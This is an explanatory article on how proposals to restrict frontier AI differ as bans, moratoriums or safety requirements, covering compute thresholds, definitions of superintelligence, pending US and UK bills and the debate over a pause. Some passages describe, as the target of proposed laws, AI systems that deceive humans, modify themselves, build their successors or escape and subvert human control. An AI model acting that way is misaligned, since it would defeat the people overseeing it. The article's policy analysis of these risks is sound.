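# Ban, moratorium or safety requirement: what the terms mean in proposals to restrict advanced AI

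## What is to be restricted, and seven questions to ask of any restriction

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed legal limits on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. The proposals rely on three kinds of rule: bans, moratoriums and safety requirements. Bans and moratoriums are both prohibitions, meaning rules that forbid something. A ban stands until lawmakers, or the parties to a treaty, repeal it. A moratorium, which most people call a pause, is meant to be temporary and ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A safety requirement allows an activity only to those who meet stated duties or standards, for instance by passing a test or holding a licence.

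The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, calls all such measures "capability restraint". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. A ban involves only red-lighting, while a safety requirement mostly sets out how to green-light further steps. A moratorium starts with red-lighting and raises the problem of how to move to green-lighting. Carlsmith warns that this problem may become urgent quite quickly if a worldwide halt cannot hold for long.

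The demands have changed a good deal in under four years. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind that letter, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In July 2026 US House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, built on audits and risk assessments, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Later that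 month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until new rules exist. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Congress also had before it a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, each of which would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models.

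Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but legal and campaign texts use different thresholds. Hardin's announcement describes AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, whereas the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the bill itself as covering a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Only the summary's wording would cover a model that exactly matches human ability. "A broad range" is also a much lower threshold than "essentially all", and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that some models already on sale meet it.

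### How a company builds and releases a frontier model

A company makes a frontier model in several steps, and a law can apply to any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into six stages, which often overlap.

Developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean and filter it. A rule could apply even at this stage, since, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, emerging research suggests that developers can build strong safeguards against harmful capabilities into a system through their choice of training data.

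The next stage is pretraining, which is what most people mean by training a model. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to correct its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

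The developer then adapts the base model in a stage called post-training, which includes fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, an automatic signal rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Because testing is repeated as the model changes, a law that requires "a test before release" has to specify which version must be tested and what counts as a new version.

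Engineers turn the model into a product by adding a chat window, filters that catch harmful requests, and "scaffolding" software that lets the model plan ahead and use tools. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that includes it. Some safeguards are in the system rather than the model, which matters when drafting a safety standard for either one.

Unqualified, "deployment" means making a model available to customers or the public. But a company can use a model internally long before that. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts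 that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. If so, a rule that applies only from public release would take effect after that first use. Kwon and Casper found this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, under which a system that never leaves the company would face no enforcement, whatever it could do. Other texts are less clear, because "deploy" can often mean more than public or commercial release.

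Developers continue to monitor and fine-tune a model after its release, so the model that a regulator approved in March may differ slightly from the one people are using in June.

A recent case shows why it matters which stage is restricted. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). "Anthropic has paused" is therefore true only of pretraining for one model. For legislation, Amodei proposed risk assessments before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

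### Training compute

Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so legislators who want to single out the most powerful models have mostly relied on training compute instead. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. A compute threshold is the level of training compute above which a legal rule applies.

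The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10^27 operations would take a standard laptop 30 million years, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer. Lowering the exponent by one divides the number by ten, so a run of 10^26 operations would take the laptop about three million years, and a run of 10^25 about 300,000. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

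For years, more compute reliably meant a better model, so a compute threshold was a decent proxy for capability. That link has weakened. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when a model is used. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law that relied on a 10^26 threshold alone could miss them. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden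 Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation somewhat easier to trust.

Other measures can also miss gains in capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

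### Seven questions

Two proposals with the same label can differ more than two with different labels, so it helps to ask the same seven questions of each one, whatever it is called.

1. What does the rule forbid? It might be a large pretraining run, internal use, public release, or a type of system such as superintelligence at any stage. The SAFE AI Act draft would reach something else again: as Hashim and colleagues report, the government could require companies to set bounds on how fast capabilities grow, and to keep to them.

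2. To whom does it apply? Sanders and Casar would bind every "person or entity". The original FRONTIER Act, in WLRN's account, based its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources.

3. From when? Under the SAFE AI Act draft the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a long time in this industry.

4. Until when? The answer is the exit condition: what must be true for the restriction to end. It can be a date, a finding of fact, or nothing at all short of repeal.

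5. Who must prove what? Whoever carries the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. With frontier models it often is unclear, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, results in tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world. The placing of the burden may therefore settle more cases than the tests do.

6. Who decides? It could be a legislature, a regulator, a court or some body of scientists. The people who do the testing need not be the people who decide, and here the bills part ways: the SAFE AI Act draft has government evaluators test the models, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts leave that to independent organisations.

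7. What happens to violators? The Sanders–Casar bill threatens up to 20 years in prison for some offences. A company that breaks a pause of its own choosing may face nothing worse than embarrassment.

A rule's name settles few of these questions. A ban can be narrow and carry a small fine, while a safety requirement can cover every developer in the country and carry a prison sentence. The name should indicate how long the prohibition lasts and whether a company can do anything to be released from it.

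### A new medicine under each rule

Suppose a company develops a new sleeping pill, and a few early patients suffer liver damage. Lawmakers could respond in three ways.

| | Ban | Two-year moratorium | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Selling the pill | Selling the pill | Selling the pill without the regulator's approval |
| To whom does it apply? | Everyone | Everyone | Any seller without approval |
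| From when? | The day the law takes effect | The day the law takes effect | The day the law takes effect |
| Until when? | Until the legislature repeals it | Until the two years are up | Until approval, for that seller; the duty itself stays |
| Who must prove what? | Nobody; evidence is only an argument for repeal | Nobody; the date is enough | The company must show that the pill is safe and works |
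| Who decides? | The legislature | The legislature, when it sets the date | The regulator |
| What happens to violators? | Fines or prison | Fines or prison | Fines, prison or loss of approval |

Suppose that two years later, good trials show that the liver damage had another cause. Under the ban, the pill stays off the market, and the company can only lobby. Under the moratorium, the pill goes on sale because the set date has passed, and it would have done so even without any trials. Under the safety requirement, it goes on sale because the company ran the trials and the regulator accepted them. If the trials had gone badly, only the moratorium would have allowed the pill to be sold.

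On the first day, though, all three rules bar the company from selling. Real drug regulation uses the form in the last column, known as prior approval, and it starts early. Kwon and Casper note that pharmaceutical companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, whereas duties on AI developers apply mainly at external release.

### One demand under several names

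People often use these terms interchangeably in public argument. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, supported the 2025 demand on superintelligence in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, written for Transformer in February 2026. The article has "moratorium" in the headline, "pause" in the line beneath it and "prohibition" in the first paragraph. Editors often write headlines, but the body of the article mixes the terms too. Hunt reports a demand for a "prohibition", explains that signatories want work "paused" until scientists agree that it is safe, and then asks about the prospects for an international "moratorium".

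Applying the seven questions to the article makes its ambiguities easier to locate. The headline refers to forbidding research, but the text refers to forbidding development. Hunt says the restriction would end once there is agreement among scientists and public support, but also that it would last for "the foreseeable future", which sets no test for when to lift it. Hunt also wants development to proceed only in a safe and controllable manner and favours "targeted regulation" of the most powerful models, which is how people describe a safety requirement. The precedents are mixed too, since the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines are bans, while British fertility clinics operate under licence. Hunt does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

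Someone could agree with every line of the article and go on to support any of three quite different laws, though an opinion piece need not read like a bill. One reader, commenting beneath the article, agreed with Hunt that there must be a moratorium on "all future AI features", which the article never demands.

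## Ban: a prohibition with no built-in end

A ban lasts until lawmakers or treaty parties repeal it. It does not expire on a set date or end automatically because of a scientific finding, and a developer cannot get an exception by showing that its own system is safe.

Even a "permanent" ban can be repealed, because no legislature can bind a later one. Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, but a future Congress could repeal that ban like any other statute. Unless it did, companies would have no way to get permission from a regulator. According to the sponsors' one-page summary, the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but the summary mentions no power to approve it.

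A ban can also come with a duty to review it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs amending. This review is not an exit condition, because the Commission can only propose a change, and the prohibitions stay in force unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments pass it.

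### Systems, capabilities, methods and uses

A ban on superintelligence forbids a kind of system, so nobody may build one for any purpose. Other bans forbid a capability, a method or a use. Some kinds of ban are much easier to draft and enforce than others.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Act as adopted lists eight practices. Two are harmful manipulation through deceptive techniques and harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty. The others are social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and live facial recognition by police in public places. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover,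 whichever is higher.

None of the eight prohibitions depends on how intelligent a system is. Software that reads emotions is illegal in an office but may be legal in a hospital, because the Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. An inspector only has to establish how the employer used the software. The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a ban of this type would do little about a system that became dangerous during training.

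Even Article 5 is partly a system of prior approval. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child or a suspect in certain serious crimes, if a court or an independent authority agrees beforehand. The medical exception, by contrast, only limits what the ban covers, and nobody has to apply for it.

A ban on a capability forbids any system that can do a certain thing, even if no one uses it that way. The Sanders–Casar bill also includes such a ban. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would forbid systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

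In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, subvert or get around the human authorities, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. Intelligence is not the test, despite the bill's title. Bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law.

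A ban on a method forbids a way of building AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But in the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar promises to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which describes a ban on a capability. A company that owns a model able to design its own successor, but has human engineers do the work, would comply with a ban on the method and violate a ban on the capability. Officials would have to watch what goes on inside the company to enforce the ban on the method, and test the model to enforce the ban on the capability.

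### How four texts define superintelligence

It is much harder to say what a ban on superintelligence forbids than what Article 5 forbids. The word has also become less helpful. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the administration to write "super intelligence" wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". A statute that uses the term more narrowly has to define it.

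The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and has more than 71,000 signatures. The definition is in a paragraph of context above the statement, and the statement itself does not define the term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, has published a draft treaty that also defines the term, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both texts allow for an end to the prohibition, so neither proposes a ban in the strict sense, but a ban could use either definition.

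Two definitions come from Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) defines superintelligence without banning it. The other definition is in the Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors described differently on September 3, 2026, than when they introduced it on September 23.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What depends on the definition |
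|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | What the signatories want forbidden; no legal force |
| Scher and colleagues | AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" | The treaty's aim; its limits rest on training compute and research |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | AI that works autonomously for long stretches, matches or exceeds humans "across most domains or tasks", and might modify itself in ways that escape human control | What government testers must look for |
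| Sanders and Casar, September 3 | AI that matches or exceeds humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity | What nobody may develop or deploy |
| Sanders and Casar, September 23 | AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity | What nobody may develop or deploy |

Hawley and Blumenthal join their three traits with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them is not superintelligence under their definition. The September 3 summary uses almost the same phrase about matching or exceeding humans, but treats meeting that condition alone as enough to qualify. Both texts also include AI that someone could "easily" modify to qualify, which could cover a model whose developer has switched some abilities off.

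The sponsors narrowed their description between September 3 and September 23. They dropped systems that only equal humans and replaced "a broad range" with the more demanding "most domains". The summary had also described AI capable of "undermining" the US government as dangerous, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it.

The first change could have mattered immediately. On September 3, the day of the summary, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence surpasses it. If the summary had been law, Brockman's remark would have helped a prosecutor show a violation, but it would have proved little under the "exceeds"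 wording.

### A system that proves theorems but misreads pictures

These differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical system that falls between the definitions, such as one that proves famous open conjectures and speeds up AI research but gets simple questions about pictures wrong.

Both of the system's strengths already exist. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for years one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The Sanders–Casar press release in the Orlando Advocate lists automated AI research among the things models can already do. The system's poor eyesight, meaning that most people would do better with simple pictures, is an assumption.

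The Future of Life Institute definition would probably not cover this system, because it does not outperform all humans at interpreting pictures. A prosecutor could reply that "essentially all" allows for a few weaknesses, but vision is too large a part of human thinking to dismiss easily.

MIRI's definition excludes the imagined system more clearly, because "all" leaves no room for exceptions. Yet the draft treaty would very likely stop anyone from training it. Scher and colleagues prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and by 2025 the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had already used about four and five times that much. They also want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, which the imagined system is well on its way to doing. Their rules therefore take effect long before any AI meets the definition, which describes what they fear.

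Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, the system probably matches or exceeds humans across most domains, and a version that ran for days without help would meet the autonomy requirement. The argument would then be about self-modification, because a system that speeds up AI research in general may not be able to change itself, or to escape control by doing so. But the definition only requires that the AI could "potentially" have this ability and that the changes could "plausibly" get around human oversight. A determined official could therefore find that the system qualifies, though this would lead only to a report to Congress.

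The September 3 wording clearly covers the system, because mathematics, programming and AI research make up a fairly broad range and mistakes about pictures are irrelevant. Under the September 23 wording, the answer depends on how a court counts domains. The system does well if algebra, geometry and number theory are separate domains, but worse if reading maps, recognising faces and judging distances are separate too. The court would also have to decide which humans to compare it with, because beating an average person across most domains is far easier than beating the best specialist in each. If the system could modify its own functions, the sponsors could fall back on the ban on precursor characteristics.

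These answers have little to do with whether the system is dangerous. Bad eyesight would not stop it from breaking into computers or designing its successor, and a system that sees perfectly and excels at mathematics might be harmless. A definition that requires superiority at nearly everything could exempt a dangerous system because of an irrelevant weakness, while one that requires only broad ability could ban a very good mathematics program.

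### The objection that any definition will forbid too much

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, considers this a fatal problem. Ball made the case in a late 2025 podcast debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, transcript published by the host). The argument has four steps.

1. A ban works through a statute, and a statute has to define what it forbids.
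2. Superintelligence is a nebulous idea, and the plausible definitions of it describe what a system can do.
3. A system can be extraordinarily capable without threatening anyone. Ball imagines one that has largely solved mathematics, packs decades of scientific progress into a few years, speeds up AI research, and is better at law and programming than any human.
4. Any workable definition will therefore forbid systems that people would want.

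Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without the dangers that worry Tegmark. Parts of it arrived within roughly a year, which makes the objection more pressing than it was during the debate. Ball also predicted that regulators would allow the next model, decide that the one after it was too frightening, and ban models from that point on.

The American bill gives critics some support. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release does state that AI models can already hack into computers, create never-before-seen viruses and automate research to build smarter AI.

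Sanders and Casar could answer that these are the abilities they want to stop, and that a law is not too broad merely because the dangers it targets already exist. Roll Call reports that Casar also told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But the argument about existing dangers is more convincing for viruses than for the capacity to deceive humans, since almost any fluent chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a convincing liar. Unless the drafters narrow that item, the bill could forbid a large share of the AI now on sale.

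Tegmark argues that people can call for a ban on something before they define it. In an exchange with Ball, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that campaigners rightly said "we should ban child labor" before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". In the debate he said much the same about child pornography, where public agreement came first and experts then worked out the details. The 2025 statement was deliberately vague, to create the same political will. Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence.

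Tegmark is right that people shouldn't have to draft a bill before they can campaign against something. But the first step of Ball's argument is about statutes, and the history of child labour supports it, since lawmakers eventually had to choose specific ages. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a general minimum age of 16, raised it to 18 for hazardous jobs, and left federal officials to decide which jobs were hazardous. A birth certificate settles a child's age, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether a model exceeds humans in most domains.

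Ball's argument is weaker where it moves from "many definitions" to "any definition". The British bill avoids that step by describing the harm. Hawley and Blumenthal add a trait connected with escaping control, so a mathematics system that stayed under human control would not qualify, however capable it was. Tegmark would also rather forbid outcomes, such as overthrowing the US government, and would have companies meet safety standards that don't mention superintelligence. These approaches give developers less certainty, because a developer can count training operations in advance but may not learn whether a model can subvert the authorities until it has built and tested the model, and perhaps not even then.

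Scher and colleagues make the opposite choice and accept that their rules will forbid useful systems. They argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that too high a limit could be disastrous, so they set a low one. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, and that theirs would give up beneficial AI capabilities, though people could keep using existing models. For someone who thinks the alternative is a serious chance of extinction, that loss is reasonable to accept. Ball's argument shows that a ban would cause such losses, but not that they outweigh the risk.

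Mowshowitz points out that the loudest critics of the 2025 statement tend to believe superintelligence is not coming within the next few years, in which case a sensible ban would hardly affect AI development during that time. This is a fair reply to people who call the statement an attempt to stop all AI. It is a weaker reply to Ball, who worries that the law will be badly worded and will catch systems that are not superintelligent.

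### The objection that a ban leaves one group in charge

Ball's second objection would apply even to a perfect definition. He argues that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculation alone, and that researchers have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it under controlled conditions. If the law bans this work, only a group with special government approval can do it. That group, which might be a cartel of governments, then has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

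In the Shapira debate, Ball describes the worst outcome as tyranny, in which a small group controls an instrument of force without real democratic legitimacy and most people have very little practical say over their lives.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instructs the Energy Department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

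But the objection depends on an exemption for the approved group, and a strict ban exempts nobody, including governments. Ball came close to conceding this in an exchange that Mowshowitz describes. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever", and that he objected to the "until proven safe" condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement and had assumed that its authors meant the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

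A strict ban, with no exemptions, avoids the monopoly. But if Ball is right that researchers must build parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, such a ban also prevents them from gathering evidence that might persuade lawmakers to repeal it. Supporters who expect superintelligence to remain too dangerous will not see this as a problem. Those who hope to build it eventually need either an exemption or a way to study safety without building parts of a superintelligence.

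One commenter, Simeon, argued that people can prove safety before building and that states already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Mowshowitz agreed only in part, and doubted that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. In Mowshowitz's view, people could at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent for a research exemption. It bans chemical weapons but lets each member state make small quantities of the most dangerous agents for medical and protective research, mainly at a single approved facility. So Ball is right that a ban with such an exemption tends to concentrate the work. These laboratories have not become centres of political power, which is mildly reassuring, but a small stock of nerve agent gives its owner far less power than a working superintelligence would.

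The blogger Scott Alexander asked Ball why even the centralised version would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark thought that, without regulation, humans would lose control with a probability of over 90%. If Ball is right, almost any added risk of tyranny is too much to accept, but a closely watched monopoly might still be better than doing nothing if Tegmark's estimate is closer to the truth.

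## Moratorium: a prohibition meant to end

Unlike a ban, a moratorium has a planned end. It may end on a set date or continue until a stated event takes place. It may also be renewable, with an end date that some authority can postpone.

California's planning law allows renewable moratoriums. A city council can forbid a land use for 45 days by a four-fifths vote while it works out permanent rules. It can then extend the moratorium twice, to two years in total, with another four-fifths vote each time. Councils commonly use moratoriums to gain time. Richmond, near San Francisco, recently adopted one on data centres while officials write local rules, and Oakland is considering its own, according to KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026).

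The three kinds of moratorium differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A dated or renewable one lapses, while a conditional one stays in force. A conditional moratorium therefore suits people who fear that lawmakers will lose interest in the danger, while those who fear that lawmakers will neglect to lift the restriction are better served by a date.

A moratorium that is repeatedly renewed can also become a ban. In 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access. It extended the moratorium several times and made it permanent in 2016. Like the more recent proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, the tax moratorium restricted legislatures rather than companies.

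### The 2023 letter and its six months

The best-known call for an AI moratorium with a stated duration is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 22, 2023). It asked for a halt of "at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". The letter uses "pause" for a halt that companies agree to and "moratorium" for one that governments impose, although few people have kept to that usage since.

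The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that general AI research could continue and existing products could stay on sale. Very few developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested a compute threshold.

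It is less clear when the pause would have ended, because "at least" makes six months a minimum. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were supposed to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That sounds like a condition for ending the pause, and it could take years to meet. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Yet it also dismissed the worry about foreign rivals, arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That argument only works if the pause ends after six months. A pause that ran until the protocols were ready might have given rivals several years.

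No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. As the six months ran out, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter's authors had lost credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation they needed. By then Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, saw a British summit on AI safety as the best chance of "slowing down". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described this as a subtle reframing of the original goal. The institute marked the end of the six months with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

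A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed an American executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries, and the EU AI Act. None of these is a pause, and the two with legal force, the order and the Act, are much closer to safety requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to these measures, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter. Because the pause never began, we don't know what would have happened when its six months ended.

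### A moratorium that only Congress could end

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) sets no end date. Senator Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill with Casar. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, which it defines as sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Existing data centres could keep running, so a company could still train a new frontier model on the chips it already had.

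The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that the economic gains reach workers, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. One of those laws would also have to contain a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium under this subsection".

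Congress controls both events, subject to the president's veto. A company could not end the halt by building a cleaner data centre or a safer model, and a regulator could not lift it after studying the evidence. The halt would continue if Congress met every demand on the list but left out the terminating provision. A later Congress could also end the halt with a one-line statute, without meeting any of the demands.

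A plain ban on data centres would also last until Congress passed a law to end it, so S. 4214 is very close to a ban in legal effect, despite its title. Unlike a plain ban, it states in advance what its supporters want in return for lifting it. That could matter politically, because companies that need more data centres would have a strong reason to support federal approval of AI products. Without the terminating provision, the companies could argue in court that Congress had already done enough to "ensure" that workers benefit, and judges would have to decide what that means.

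The arrangement also favours supporters of the halt. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in force indefinitely by blocking the laws that would end it.

A separate part of the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country that lacks comparable laws. The restriction on a country would end when its legislature passed such laws, not when the moratorium ended.

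### What lifts a moratorium, and who decides

Two moratoriums can forbid the same thing, such as training runs above 10^26 operations, and still be quite different rules because they end in different ways.

| The prohibition lasts until | Who can bring that about? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2029 | Nobody needs to | It ends |
| January 1, 2029, unless a regulator extends it | The regulator, by leaving it alone | It ends |
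| A regulator finds that reliable safety tests exist | Researchers and the regulator | It continues |
| Congress passes a law that ends it | Congress and the president | It continues |
| China adopts the same limit | The Chinese government | It continues |

The first is a delay, which companies can plan around. The third gives developers a reason to pay for research on testing, although success would lift the moratorium for all of them at once, including those that contributed nothing. If each developer could instead resume work by passing a test itself, the rule would be prior approval. For an American developer, the last two are in practice a ban, because nothing it does in its own laboratory will bring the end any closer. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, and it would be harder to prove that these had been met.

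Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, and written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is mainly about AI systems that could design their own successors. Favaro and Clark think it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. A serious pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark add that the terms of a credible pause must also settle what starts it, what ends it and who decides both.

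They did not specify any of the three. Jungpil Hahn, a professor of information systems at the National University of Singapore, considers this the main weakness of the proposal. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, he asks what alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend) would have to achieve before development could resume. He also asks how well researchers would need to understand the inside of a model, and which institutions would have to exist. He argues that without such criteria, a pause is "merely a deferral".

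Hahn is a little unfair to Anthropic, which wanted the option of a pause and promised research on how to create that option, but did not demand that a pause begin. His questions still need answers, and they are harder than they look. "Until alignment research catches up" cannot serve as an exit condition, because researchers disagree about how far behind it is. "Until a model passes these tests" is much more precise, but someone has to choose the tests before anyone knows what the next model can do.

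The word "deferral" fits a pause that has an end date but no criteria for lifting it. The value of such a pause depends on what people do with the time. A six-month pause would be nearly worthless if everyone just waited, but it would be worth having if regulators used it to hire staff and write rules. If a pause has neither an end date nor criteria, nobody can ever show that it should end.

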